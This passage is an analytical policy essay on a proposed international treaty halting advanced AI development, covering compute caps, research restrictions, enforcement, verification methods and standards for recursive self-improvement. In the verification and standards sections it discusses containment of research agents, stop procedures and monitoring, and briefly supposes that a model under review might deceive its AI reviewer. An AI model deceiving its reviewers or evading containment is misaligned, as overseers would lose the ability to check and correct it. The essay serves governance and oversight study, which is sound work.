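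Improving hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with sixfold yearly gains in algorithms, this would make a model of a given ability about 475 times cheaper to train after three years.

The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate under the cap, but it might slow down. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* points out that researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, so fewer chips would mean slower discoveries. Some new methods may also work only at scales the treaty forbids. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a good reason to control chips and not just the size of training runs.

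On the other hand, progress can jump. By one estimate that the drafters cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The safety report's example is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 even though it did better on many tests. GPT-5 is 0.56 points ahead on Ho and colleagues' scale, about what the best models usually gain in a year. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, and ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up.

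### Restricting the research itself

The drafters dislike limits on research but think the treaty would fail without them. Article VIII restricts:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites or getting round the compute limits;
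- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that it could continue under monitoring. Countries would have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A doctoral student who discovered how to train a language model with a tenth of the usual compute would have to report it to a national agency and tell nobody else, even though the discovery could have made useful AI affordable in poorer countries.

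The treaty would change little for most scientists. Article VIII explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and medical diagnosis. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and governments would have to explain to many of them what they could no longer study. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers and keep track of where they worked.

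*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a broader restriction. It covered any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The new wording protects more ordinary science, but "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a gap. A method that made training 10% more efficient would hardly count as dramatic, but twenty such methods would make training 6.7 times as efficient if their effects multiplied, which is more than a year's progress at the sixfold rate.

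The legal precedents are mixed and come mostly from the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the secrecy rule is compatible with freedom of speech. The government also used its controls on arms exports to restrict encryption software until 1996, by which time strong encryption had spread around the world. An efficient training method is more like encryption than a bomb, because anyone with the code can use it.

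International law would allow some restrictions. The UN's covenant on civil and political rights lets governments limit free expression by law when national security requires it. The UN's covenant on economic, social and cultural rights requires governments to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second, so the two countries would start with different obligations.

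Research limits could also make AI less safe. Salib (2026) warns in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that regulating insignificant dangers could draw attention away from bigger risks and block breakthroughs that would help make AI safe. His doubts about self-improvement concern what an AI system would choose to do, so they matter less when a company directs the research. His warning about safety work is harder to dismiss, because studying how training makes a model unsafe often means training models in new ways. Article IV allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no general exception for safety research. Adding one would help, although companies would then have a reason to label other research as safety work.

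### Enforcement and withdrawal

If one party suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

If all that failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these operations as narrow and targeted. A country that attacked would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. Parties could also take these actions against countries that had never joined.

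Attacks on countries outside the treaty would be hard to reconcile with the UN Charter. The proposed legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but that article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Members can promise each other not to object, but they can't consent on behalf of a non-member. The Security Council could authorise force against a non-member, provided none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

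Enforcement would be weakest against the two leading powers, the United States and China. The council could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The same rule would probably let either country veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country could then rely on its own intelligence services and, after that, on Protective Actions, which in this case would mean one nuclear power attacking another. The earlier draft would have let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection, although great powers might be less willing to join on those terms.

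The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. The rule about chips matters more than the notice period because a country that kept its data centres could catch up with the 2026 frontier before the others had agreed on a response. By the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ run in under three hours and a 10²⁶ run in about 12 days.

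### The 2023 compute cap and ControlAI's prohibition

An older draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), set the same cap and banned artificial general intelligence, but did not restrict research.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Oversight starts at | 10²² | 10²¹ |
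| Existing models above the cap | People may go on using them | Countries must prohibit their possession and use |
| Response to better algorithms | Restrict research and adjust the limits | Review the limits at least once a year |
| First parties | The United States and China | Any two countries that ratify |
| UN involvement | A country may appeal to the Security Council | The Secretary-General is the treaty's official keeper, and countries report suspected violations to the Security Council |
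| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 6 months |

Miotti's version is simpler and leaves scientists free to publish, but with sixfold progress each year, the yearly reviews would soon have no room to lower the cap further. In just under four years, it would have to fall a thousandfold, to the level where oversight now begins. The rule on existing models would have affected few systems in 2023, but it would now require governments to confiscate dozens of models, many of which people have already downloaded. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force, so it could become law without binding any frontier developer.

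Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, a campaign group whose plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to keep the world safe from extinction by AI for at least 20 years. Its first condition is "No AIs improving AIs". The others would forbid AI that can break out of its environment, has no known bounds, or has superhuman general abilities. The blogger starship006 (2024) considers these conditions fairly burdensome and expects the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular.

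ControlAI's proposal is the only one of the three that bans self-improvement directly. Read literally, it would forbid the coding agent even when an engineer approved its work, because one AI would be helping to improve another. It could also cover a program that only filters training data for a better model. The rule would ban even an autonomous loop that used too little compute for a cap to catch. To enforce it, inspectors would need to know who or what had done the research, whereas under a compute cap they would mainly have to count operations. A treaty could use the cap as its main limit and, for smaller projects, apply ControlAI's ban only to work done without human direction.

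In 2026 ControlAI asked Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence, with support from Conservative, Bloc Québécois and independent members of parliament. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes the milder step of overseeing AI development above a compute threshold rather than prohibiting it. Many more governments could accept oversight, but it would stop self-improvement only if the overseers could refuse permission.

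### The costs the drafters accept

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI, create openings for authoritarian rule, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and hurt industry and financial markets. They consider these drawbacks better than a race to superintelligence. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and they say many experts put the chance at about that level.

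The evidence for that figure consists of opinions. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The drafters expect that the halt might last for decades, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably refuse to give up better medicines for that long. The drafters reply that existing models and specialised tools would still bring many benefits, and that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

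They also reject the argument that AI could soon do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy enough to be given it. This is a serious objection to OpenAI's hopes for automated researchers, but an experiment in which Claude agents outperformed two people on a safety problem suggests that today's models could at least help. The draft would let people keep using those models for safety research while forbidding the next generation.

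The drafters admit that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers for authoritarian ends. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, and control might rest with one to ten people. They suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control as safeguards. But the surveillance would start as soon as the agreement took effect, while the concentration of power they fear may never happen. Researchers in countries without independent courts would have little protection if officials misused the tracking lists.

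The American lead in AI matters less if, as the drafters believe, an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its owner too. An American official who expects to control it will want to keep the lead, and no treaty text can settle that disagreement.

Their answer to concerns about secrets is weaker. Inspectors could not remove data from a site, and military facilities could receive less intrusive checks, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China without filtering it. A French or Japanese company would therefore reveal its training methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. Under the earlier draft, the agency would share details of declared training runs only if it found a violation, which would be easier for other countries to accept.

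### The nuclear precedent

The drafters' main model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which was negotiated in a UN disarmament committee, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Scher and colleagues propose a similar bargain, in which only countries that join may own large numbers of AI chips, under supervision. The nuclear treaty shows that nearly every government can accept foreign inspectors in a valuable industry if the rules don't restrict most of that industry.

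The comparison with the nuclear treaty is weakest on materials, because the amount needed for a bomb has stayed much the same for decades. Inspectors put it at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If bomb designs improved as fast as AI algorithms may be improving, 116 grams would be enough after three years. Because the amount is stable, the nuclear treaty could concentrate on materials and leave research alone, and its Article IV protects research for peaceful purposes. An AI treaty modelled on it would also have to restrict research, and the nuclear treaty offers no precedent for that.

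An AI treaty would also have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after announcing its withdrawal. Most people consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear powers small. By the drafters' reasoning, an AI treaty with the same record would be a failure, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe for everyone.

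In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher mentioned two other differences. The AI industry is very roughly 30 times larger, so more people would lose money. The second difference could help, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner as well. Countries that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but those that didn't would have at least as much reason as they have with nuclear weapons.

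The nuclear treaty also recognises five countries as nuclear powers and lets them keep their weapons, which other parties have resented for decades. The AI draft would be fairer in that it would forbid superintelligence to everyone. It would still treat countries somewhat unequally, because two would have vetoes and all others would need approval from those two countries' inspectors for larger training runs.

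### Introducing the treaty in stages

Because governments aren't ready for the full agreement, the drafters describe one way of building up to it, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin developing ways to check compliance.
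2. They exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the compute cap and the research restrictions, and test the methods of inspection.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, once they have solved the problems that made it dangerous.

Arms control has often developed in this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. With advance notice of training runs, for example, each government would know when the other was about to produce a new model. But the first two stages would not limit self-improvement, and automated research would keep making algorithms more efficient in the meantime. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year and the first three stages took three years, a cap of 10²⁴ would allow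 models better than most of the Claude models of 2026 on the day it took effect. Negotiators would do better to agree early on a method for calculating the cap and set the number last.

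## How compliance could be verified

Governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI unless they can check that their rivals are keeping them. Such checks, known as verification, are easiest for large training runs, because a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Self-improvement is harder to detect because it can consist of many small experiments, ideas that researchers share with each other, and AI agents writing code on the same chips that serve ordinary customers.

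Two studies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe possible verification methods in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mainly covers chips and training runs, and includes rough estimates from November 2024 of how long each method would take to develop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check a ban on research. These methods have to work against governments with secret projects, known companies that break the rules, and small groups of researchers acting alone.

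### Why small experiments escape notice

Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed less than the capacity of eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations, to develop about half of those methods. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

The time a piece of work takes is easy to estimate:

time = operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

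The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Work | Operations | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small experiment | 10²¹ | 16 | 1.8 days |
| A run at the draft treaty's monitoring threshold | 10²² | 16 | 18 days |
| A run at the draft treaty's cap | 10²⁴ | 16 | 5 years |
| The same run on a larger cluster | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 29 days |

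The treaty's drafters give shorter times for 16 chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which is roughly 2.5 times as fast.

The owner of 16 chips, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, could run about 200 small experiments a year while staying well below any compute limit. Even a forbidden training run might escape notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, although it could reach the cap in a month.

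Inspectors would have some advantages. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need many chips to test its ideas. The research also takes rare skills, and most people obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

Automating AI research would remove some of these advantages. A secret project today needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do most of the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and fewer people will know enough to report it. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

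### Checking the chips

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Under the draft treaty, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. New chips would be fairly easy to add, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace, and a register can't reveal a chip that its owner never declared.

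Chips could also help to prove where they are. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would mean that the chip was no more than 150 kilometres away. The chip would sign the reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. A 2024 estimate was that this method would take two to four years to develop.

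Inspectors visiting a data centre would compare the chips with the register and install cameras to make sure nobody moved any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

A small random sample is enough to catch a large diversion. If an owner has removed 500 chips from a hall of 10,000, inspectors who check 60 positions have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. But if the owner has removed only 16, they have to check about 1,700 for the same chance.

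Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing, but inspectors could restrict their use for training by slowing the connections between them. To train a large model, thousands of chips must constantly share updates, while answering a user's question sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow links between groups. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This method needs no access to code and works with existing equipment, though better ways of training over slow connections would weaken it.

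Inspectors could also ask for a complete record of a training run and repeat parts of it to see whether the results match. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which is one reason the estimate for this method was one to five years. Measuring power use is less intrusive, but an operator could disguise training as ordinary use by making it perhaps 20% less efficient.

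After verifying as much of the work as they can, inspectors have to work out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a violation. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the computing is equivalent to 1,000 chips, so even inspectors who accounted for 99% of it could miss a forbidden run every 29 days. Honest operators can also leave some computing unaccounted for, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A declared run of 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the difference would be enough for five runs at the treaty's cap.

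Slow connections would not stop AI agents from doing research, since the agents could work within one group of chips. To detect such research, inspectors would need software that screened users' requests and the models' outputs. Many AI companies already screen for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything, or to stop users from disguising their requests.

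Scher also proposes reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters to see whether it contains new methods. A secret team could develop a method on a few hidden chips, but would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors would know about most large clusters. Checking these runs is therefore more likely to work than looking for the small experiments. The review would still miss a team that had a large enough undiscovered data centre.

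### Checking the people

Interviews can reveal what sensors would miss, such as a project a company has discussed but not started. They work only if people tell the truth, and researchers may be afraid to if their own government is running a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviewing people in neutral locations and guaranteeing their immunity and safety. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

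Scher ranks whistleblowing first among the methods for finding secret projects and suggests offering whistleblowers rewards, anonymous channels and asylum for their whole families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

The chance that an insider reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one with ten people has a 10% chance. Replacing researchers with AI agents would therefore make a project less likely to be exposed this way, even if it used just as many chips.

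Governments could also keep track of where researchers work and what they publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. A group of AI experts who suddenly left their jobs and stopped publishing might be a similar clue. Scher's list also includes monitoring software on work computers and secure offices where nobody may bring a phone.

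An embedded auditor works full-time inside an organisation that could easily break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. The draft treaty would let the United States and China place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI developers. The auditors could follow a project from week to week, and Scher proposes that AI systems help them by reviewing the organisation's code. They would miss work done at other sites.

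| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Declared chips that go missing or move | Chips that nobody declared | Low | Under a year for a basic register |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | What the chips compute; hidden sites | Moderate | Under a year |
| Checks on computing | Large training runs; with access to content, research by AI | Small experiments on unmonitored chips; disguised work | Low for connection limits, high for code and content | From under a year to five years |
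| Interviews | Plans, secret projects, false records | People who lie or know little | Moderate | Under a year |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation that an insider understands | Small, loyal or heavily automated teams | Low | Under a year |
| Monitoring of researchers | Experts who move to secret work | Unknown researchers; AI agents | High | Under a year for tracking jobs |
| Embedded auditors | Forbidden work inside a known organisation | Work elsewhere, or that staff conceal | High | Could start early if the host grants access |

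Auditors and company records matter more than chip counts for verifying a rule that requires human approval of certain decisions. An auditor could check who approved a large training run, what that person had read, and whether the work had started before the approval. Scher suggests that companies keep a cryptographically signed record of their code, which would help reveal later changes.

### How weak checks combine

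Several imperfect checks can be worth more than one good one. If each inspection has a probability p of finding a violation, and the inspections are independent, then:

chance that at least one of n inspections finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each inspection has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that ten independent inspections all miss it is about 11% (0.8¹⁰), so there is an 89% chance that at least one will detect it.

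Repeated inspections aren't independent. If a government hides its chips in an undeclared tunnel, ten visits to its declared data centres will all miss them. Inspectors with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and the host learns from each visit. Suppose half of all violators hide so well that no visit finds them, and each visit has a 40% chance of catching each of the others. A single visit would catch 20% of violators on average, but ten visits would catch only about half, and a hundred would catch hardly any more.

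Verification works better when it combines checks that fail for different reasons. A whistleblower can reveal a facility hidden in a tunnel where no inspector would have thought to look, and records of chip sales may show that someone bought more chips than they declared. Inspectors could use either clue to decide where to go next.

Inspectors also have to arrive before a training run finishes. The draft treaty allows each country to receive up to 20 challenge inspections a year, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. If inspectors spread them evenly, a 29-day training run would overlap with one or two. If each inspection had a 20% chance of detecting the run, the chance of catching it before it finished would be 20% with one inspection and 36% with two. Inspectors might find evidence later, but by then the model would exist and somebody could have copied it.

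More checks also produce more false alarms. If an honest site had a 5% chance of looking guilty at each independent inspection, it would have about a 40% chance of looking guilty at least once in ten inspections. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that searchers never found. An AI agreement would need a way to resolve suspicions before anyone acted on them, especially if it permitted attacks on data centres.

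### Trade and military secrets

The checks that reveal the most about self-improvement also expose the most valuable information. An inspector who can judge whether a training method is new can probably explain it to a competitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that if AI becomes central to national power, governments may guard a model's code and parameters as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

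Inspectors could learn whether a company had complied without seeing the evidence themselves. A trusted data centre could repeat part of a training run and report only whether it matched the declaration. An AI system could read the company's code and report only suspected violations. But both governments would have to trust the computers and the AI reviewer, and either might suspect the other of tampering with them. The reviewer could also make mistakes, or the model under review might deceive it.

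A simpler method is to restrict the inspectors, who could live on site and have limited contact with their own country. The draft treaty would require both the inspected country and the one that asked for the inspection to approve the team. It would also allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive military sites. Governments would probably insist on these limits to access, but a military site is an obvious place for a secret project. Keeping AI chips in a different building from other military computers would let inspectors see the chips without seeing everything else.

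Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access procedure, the host may cover sensitive equipment or switch off computer screens as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns. This suits chemical plants better than AI laboratories because chemicals can leave traces in pipes and soil. A company could delete its code during the 24 hours that the draft treaty gives it to admit a challenge inspection. Officials could watch the site and search vehicles in the meantime, but that would only stop people from driving the chips away.

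### Embedded evaluators

Some AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators in without a treaty, following Amodei's proposal of September 2026. These evaluators resemble embedded auditors, but they work under contracts with the companies they assess.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on how to make their work credible. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much less worried about superintelligence. The letter has five conditions:

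- Evaluators must be independent. AI companies may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, and only through a process with a time limit.
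- Companies must not retaliate, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they reach unwelcome conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, fall short of these conditions, although they offer considerable access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions from different stages of training, depending on each assessment's needs. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee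 the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo's terms also limit what the public will learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of them. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

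The four assessments mostly concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. None is explicitly assigned to measure how much of OpenAI's research is now done by AI, or how much that speeds up the research. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can investigate these questions. If governments set a common threshold for self-improvement, they would have to add these measurements to the evaluators' work.

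Independence is also a problem. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make them less useful to evaluators, whoever is right about the firings.

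Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions the forum's independence. Many of its twelve member organisations share people and depend on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI's dangers. Some of their leaders have also worked for AI companies. The letter's specific bans cover an evaluator's ties to the companies, while shared funders and past jobs come under a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. That may be enough for a voluntary scheme, but a government asked to halt its country's AI development would want inspectors whose pay and appointment didn't depend on the companies or the shared funders.

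Evaluators also need some influence over how developers act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little effect on decisions about frontier development. OpenAI has given outsiders access, but it still decides whether to stop development.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical factories. Governments declared 97 former production facilities, and in 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

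The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

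That history suggests that the whistleblower calculation can overestimate the chance of exposure. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. With 30,000 employees, each with a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the formula gives a 95% chance of exposure in the first year, but Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the treaty took effect. The employees lived under the same secret police, most couldn't leave the country, and many knew only their own part of the work. An authoritarian government could hide an AI project in the same way and would need far fewer people.

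Inspections have limits too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the treaty's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Any party to the convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the host can't refuse, but no government has ever demanded one. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto over such inspections, which might make them even less likely.

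Governments negotiated for more than six years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch determined cheaters and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Both problems were worse than for chemical weapons, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines.

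A large training run is like a chemical plant in that it needs a big site and suppliers that inspectors can trace. Small AI experiments are more like biological research, and the objections the United States raised in 2001 to a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention would apply to them almost unchanged. An AI agreement could therefore include routine inspections of large data centres from the start, but it would have to rely mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers to find secret research on a few chips.

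## International technical standards

Evaluators can compare developers fairly only if they measure the same things in the same way. A technical standard is a document that sets out a measurement, design or procedure that experts have agreed on. On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed global standards for frontier AI that would cover recursive self-improvement (RSI). By early December the main bodies that might write them had published nothing specific to RSI.

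### How a standard becomes binding

In 1905 a steam boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules two years later, and other states wrote different ones. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a single code. The society couldn't enforce it, but state after state made it law.

A standard can also become binding without a law. Shops that take payment cards have to follow a security standard because their contracts with banks require it. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, or charge it more.

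Regulators can make a voluntary certificate hard to avoid. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process* describes a March 2026 US plan to certify new kinds of space mission. Operators would apply voluntarily, but the agency that licenses satellite radio could waive its own debris rules for operators that held the certificate and followed its terms.

Trade law gives international standards some force too. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country can therefore end up with rules it had little part in writing. The obligation covers goods, and it is unclear whether it would apply to an AI model that customers use over the internet.

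In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This would give customers a reason to comply, but it would have less influence on China, which has capable models of its own.

### What a standard for self-improvement would contain

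A useful standard would need at least six parts, each with a requirement that an auditor could check.

| Part | Requirement | What experts would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of research automation | The developer regularly reports a figure that every developer calculates in the same way | Whether to count time, tasks or results |
| Human approval | A named person approves large training runs, changes to a new model's tests, and the model's use on its successor | How much time and evidence that person needs |
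| Log of changes | A record that AI agents can't edit shows who or what changed the training code, data and parameters | Who may read it, and for how long the developer keeps it |
| Containment | Research agents can't reach the open internet or alter the systems that monitor them | Which tools the agents may use |
| Stop procedure | Staff hold regular drills and halt all agents and training runs within a set time | Who can give the order |
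| Conditions for resuming | The developer finds the cause, fixes it and shows an outside assessor that the fix works | Who decides that the evidence is good enough |

The first part is probably the hardest. One candidate measure is OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays. But if faster agents did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6, even though people were doing no more of the research. A standard would have to correct for speed or count completed tasks instead.

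The time limit for stopping agents also depends on how many are running. If a company ran 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic has, they would do about 290 hours of work in the 35 seconds OpenAI allows for a halt. A drill should therefore also test whether staff can find and undo what the agents did before stopping.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asks the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier AI, including recursive self-improvement. It argues that American companies are at the frontier and that the country has a privileged position in finance, trade and defence. The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the alternative is a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system".

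According to InfoCom, OpenAI gives three reasons why national efforts aren't enough: countries have different rules for evaluating models and reporting incidents, they struggle to coordinate when each acts alone, and expertise in frontier AI is unevenly spread.

The work would run through national industry bodies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It would build on the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and evaluate advanced models. In *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, Constantin (2026) names ten countries that OpenAI listed as having such an institute: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

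The standards could cover three areas:

- **Measurement.** Developers would track progress relevant to RSI and how much autonomous research takes place inside the company.
- **Human oversight.** The standards would identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review.
- **Incidents.** Companies would classify, track and report incidents using common severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, that this should include incidents in test settings before deployment.

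None of the three areas covers containment, stopping or the conditions for resuming. Earlier that month, OpenAI had promised to seek compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". The September proposal provides only for a human review and does not specify what the reviewer must do if the research looks unsafe.

OpenAI also gives no figure for how much automation is too much. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* reports OpenAI's view that the decision whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement (RSI) must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Legislatures would have to make those choices, because a committee of engineers can't.

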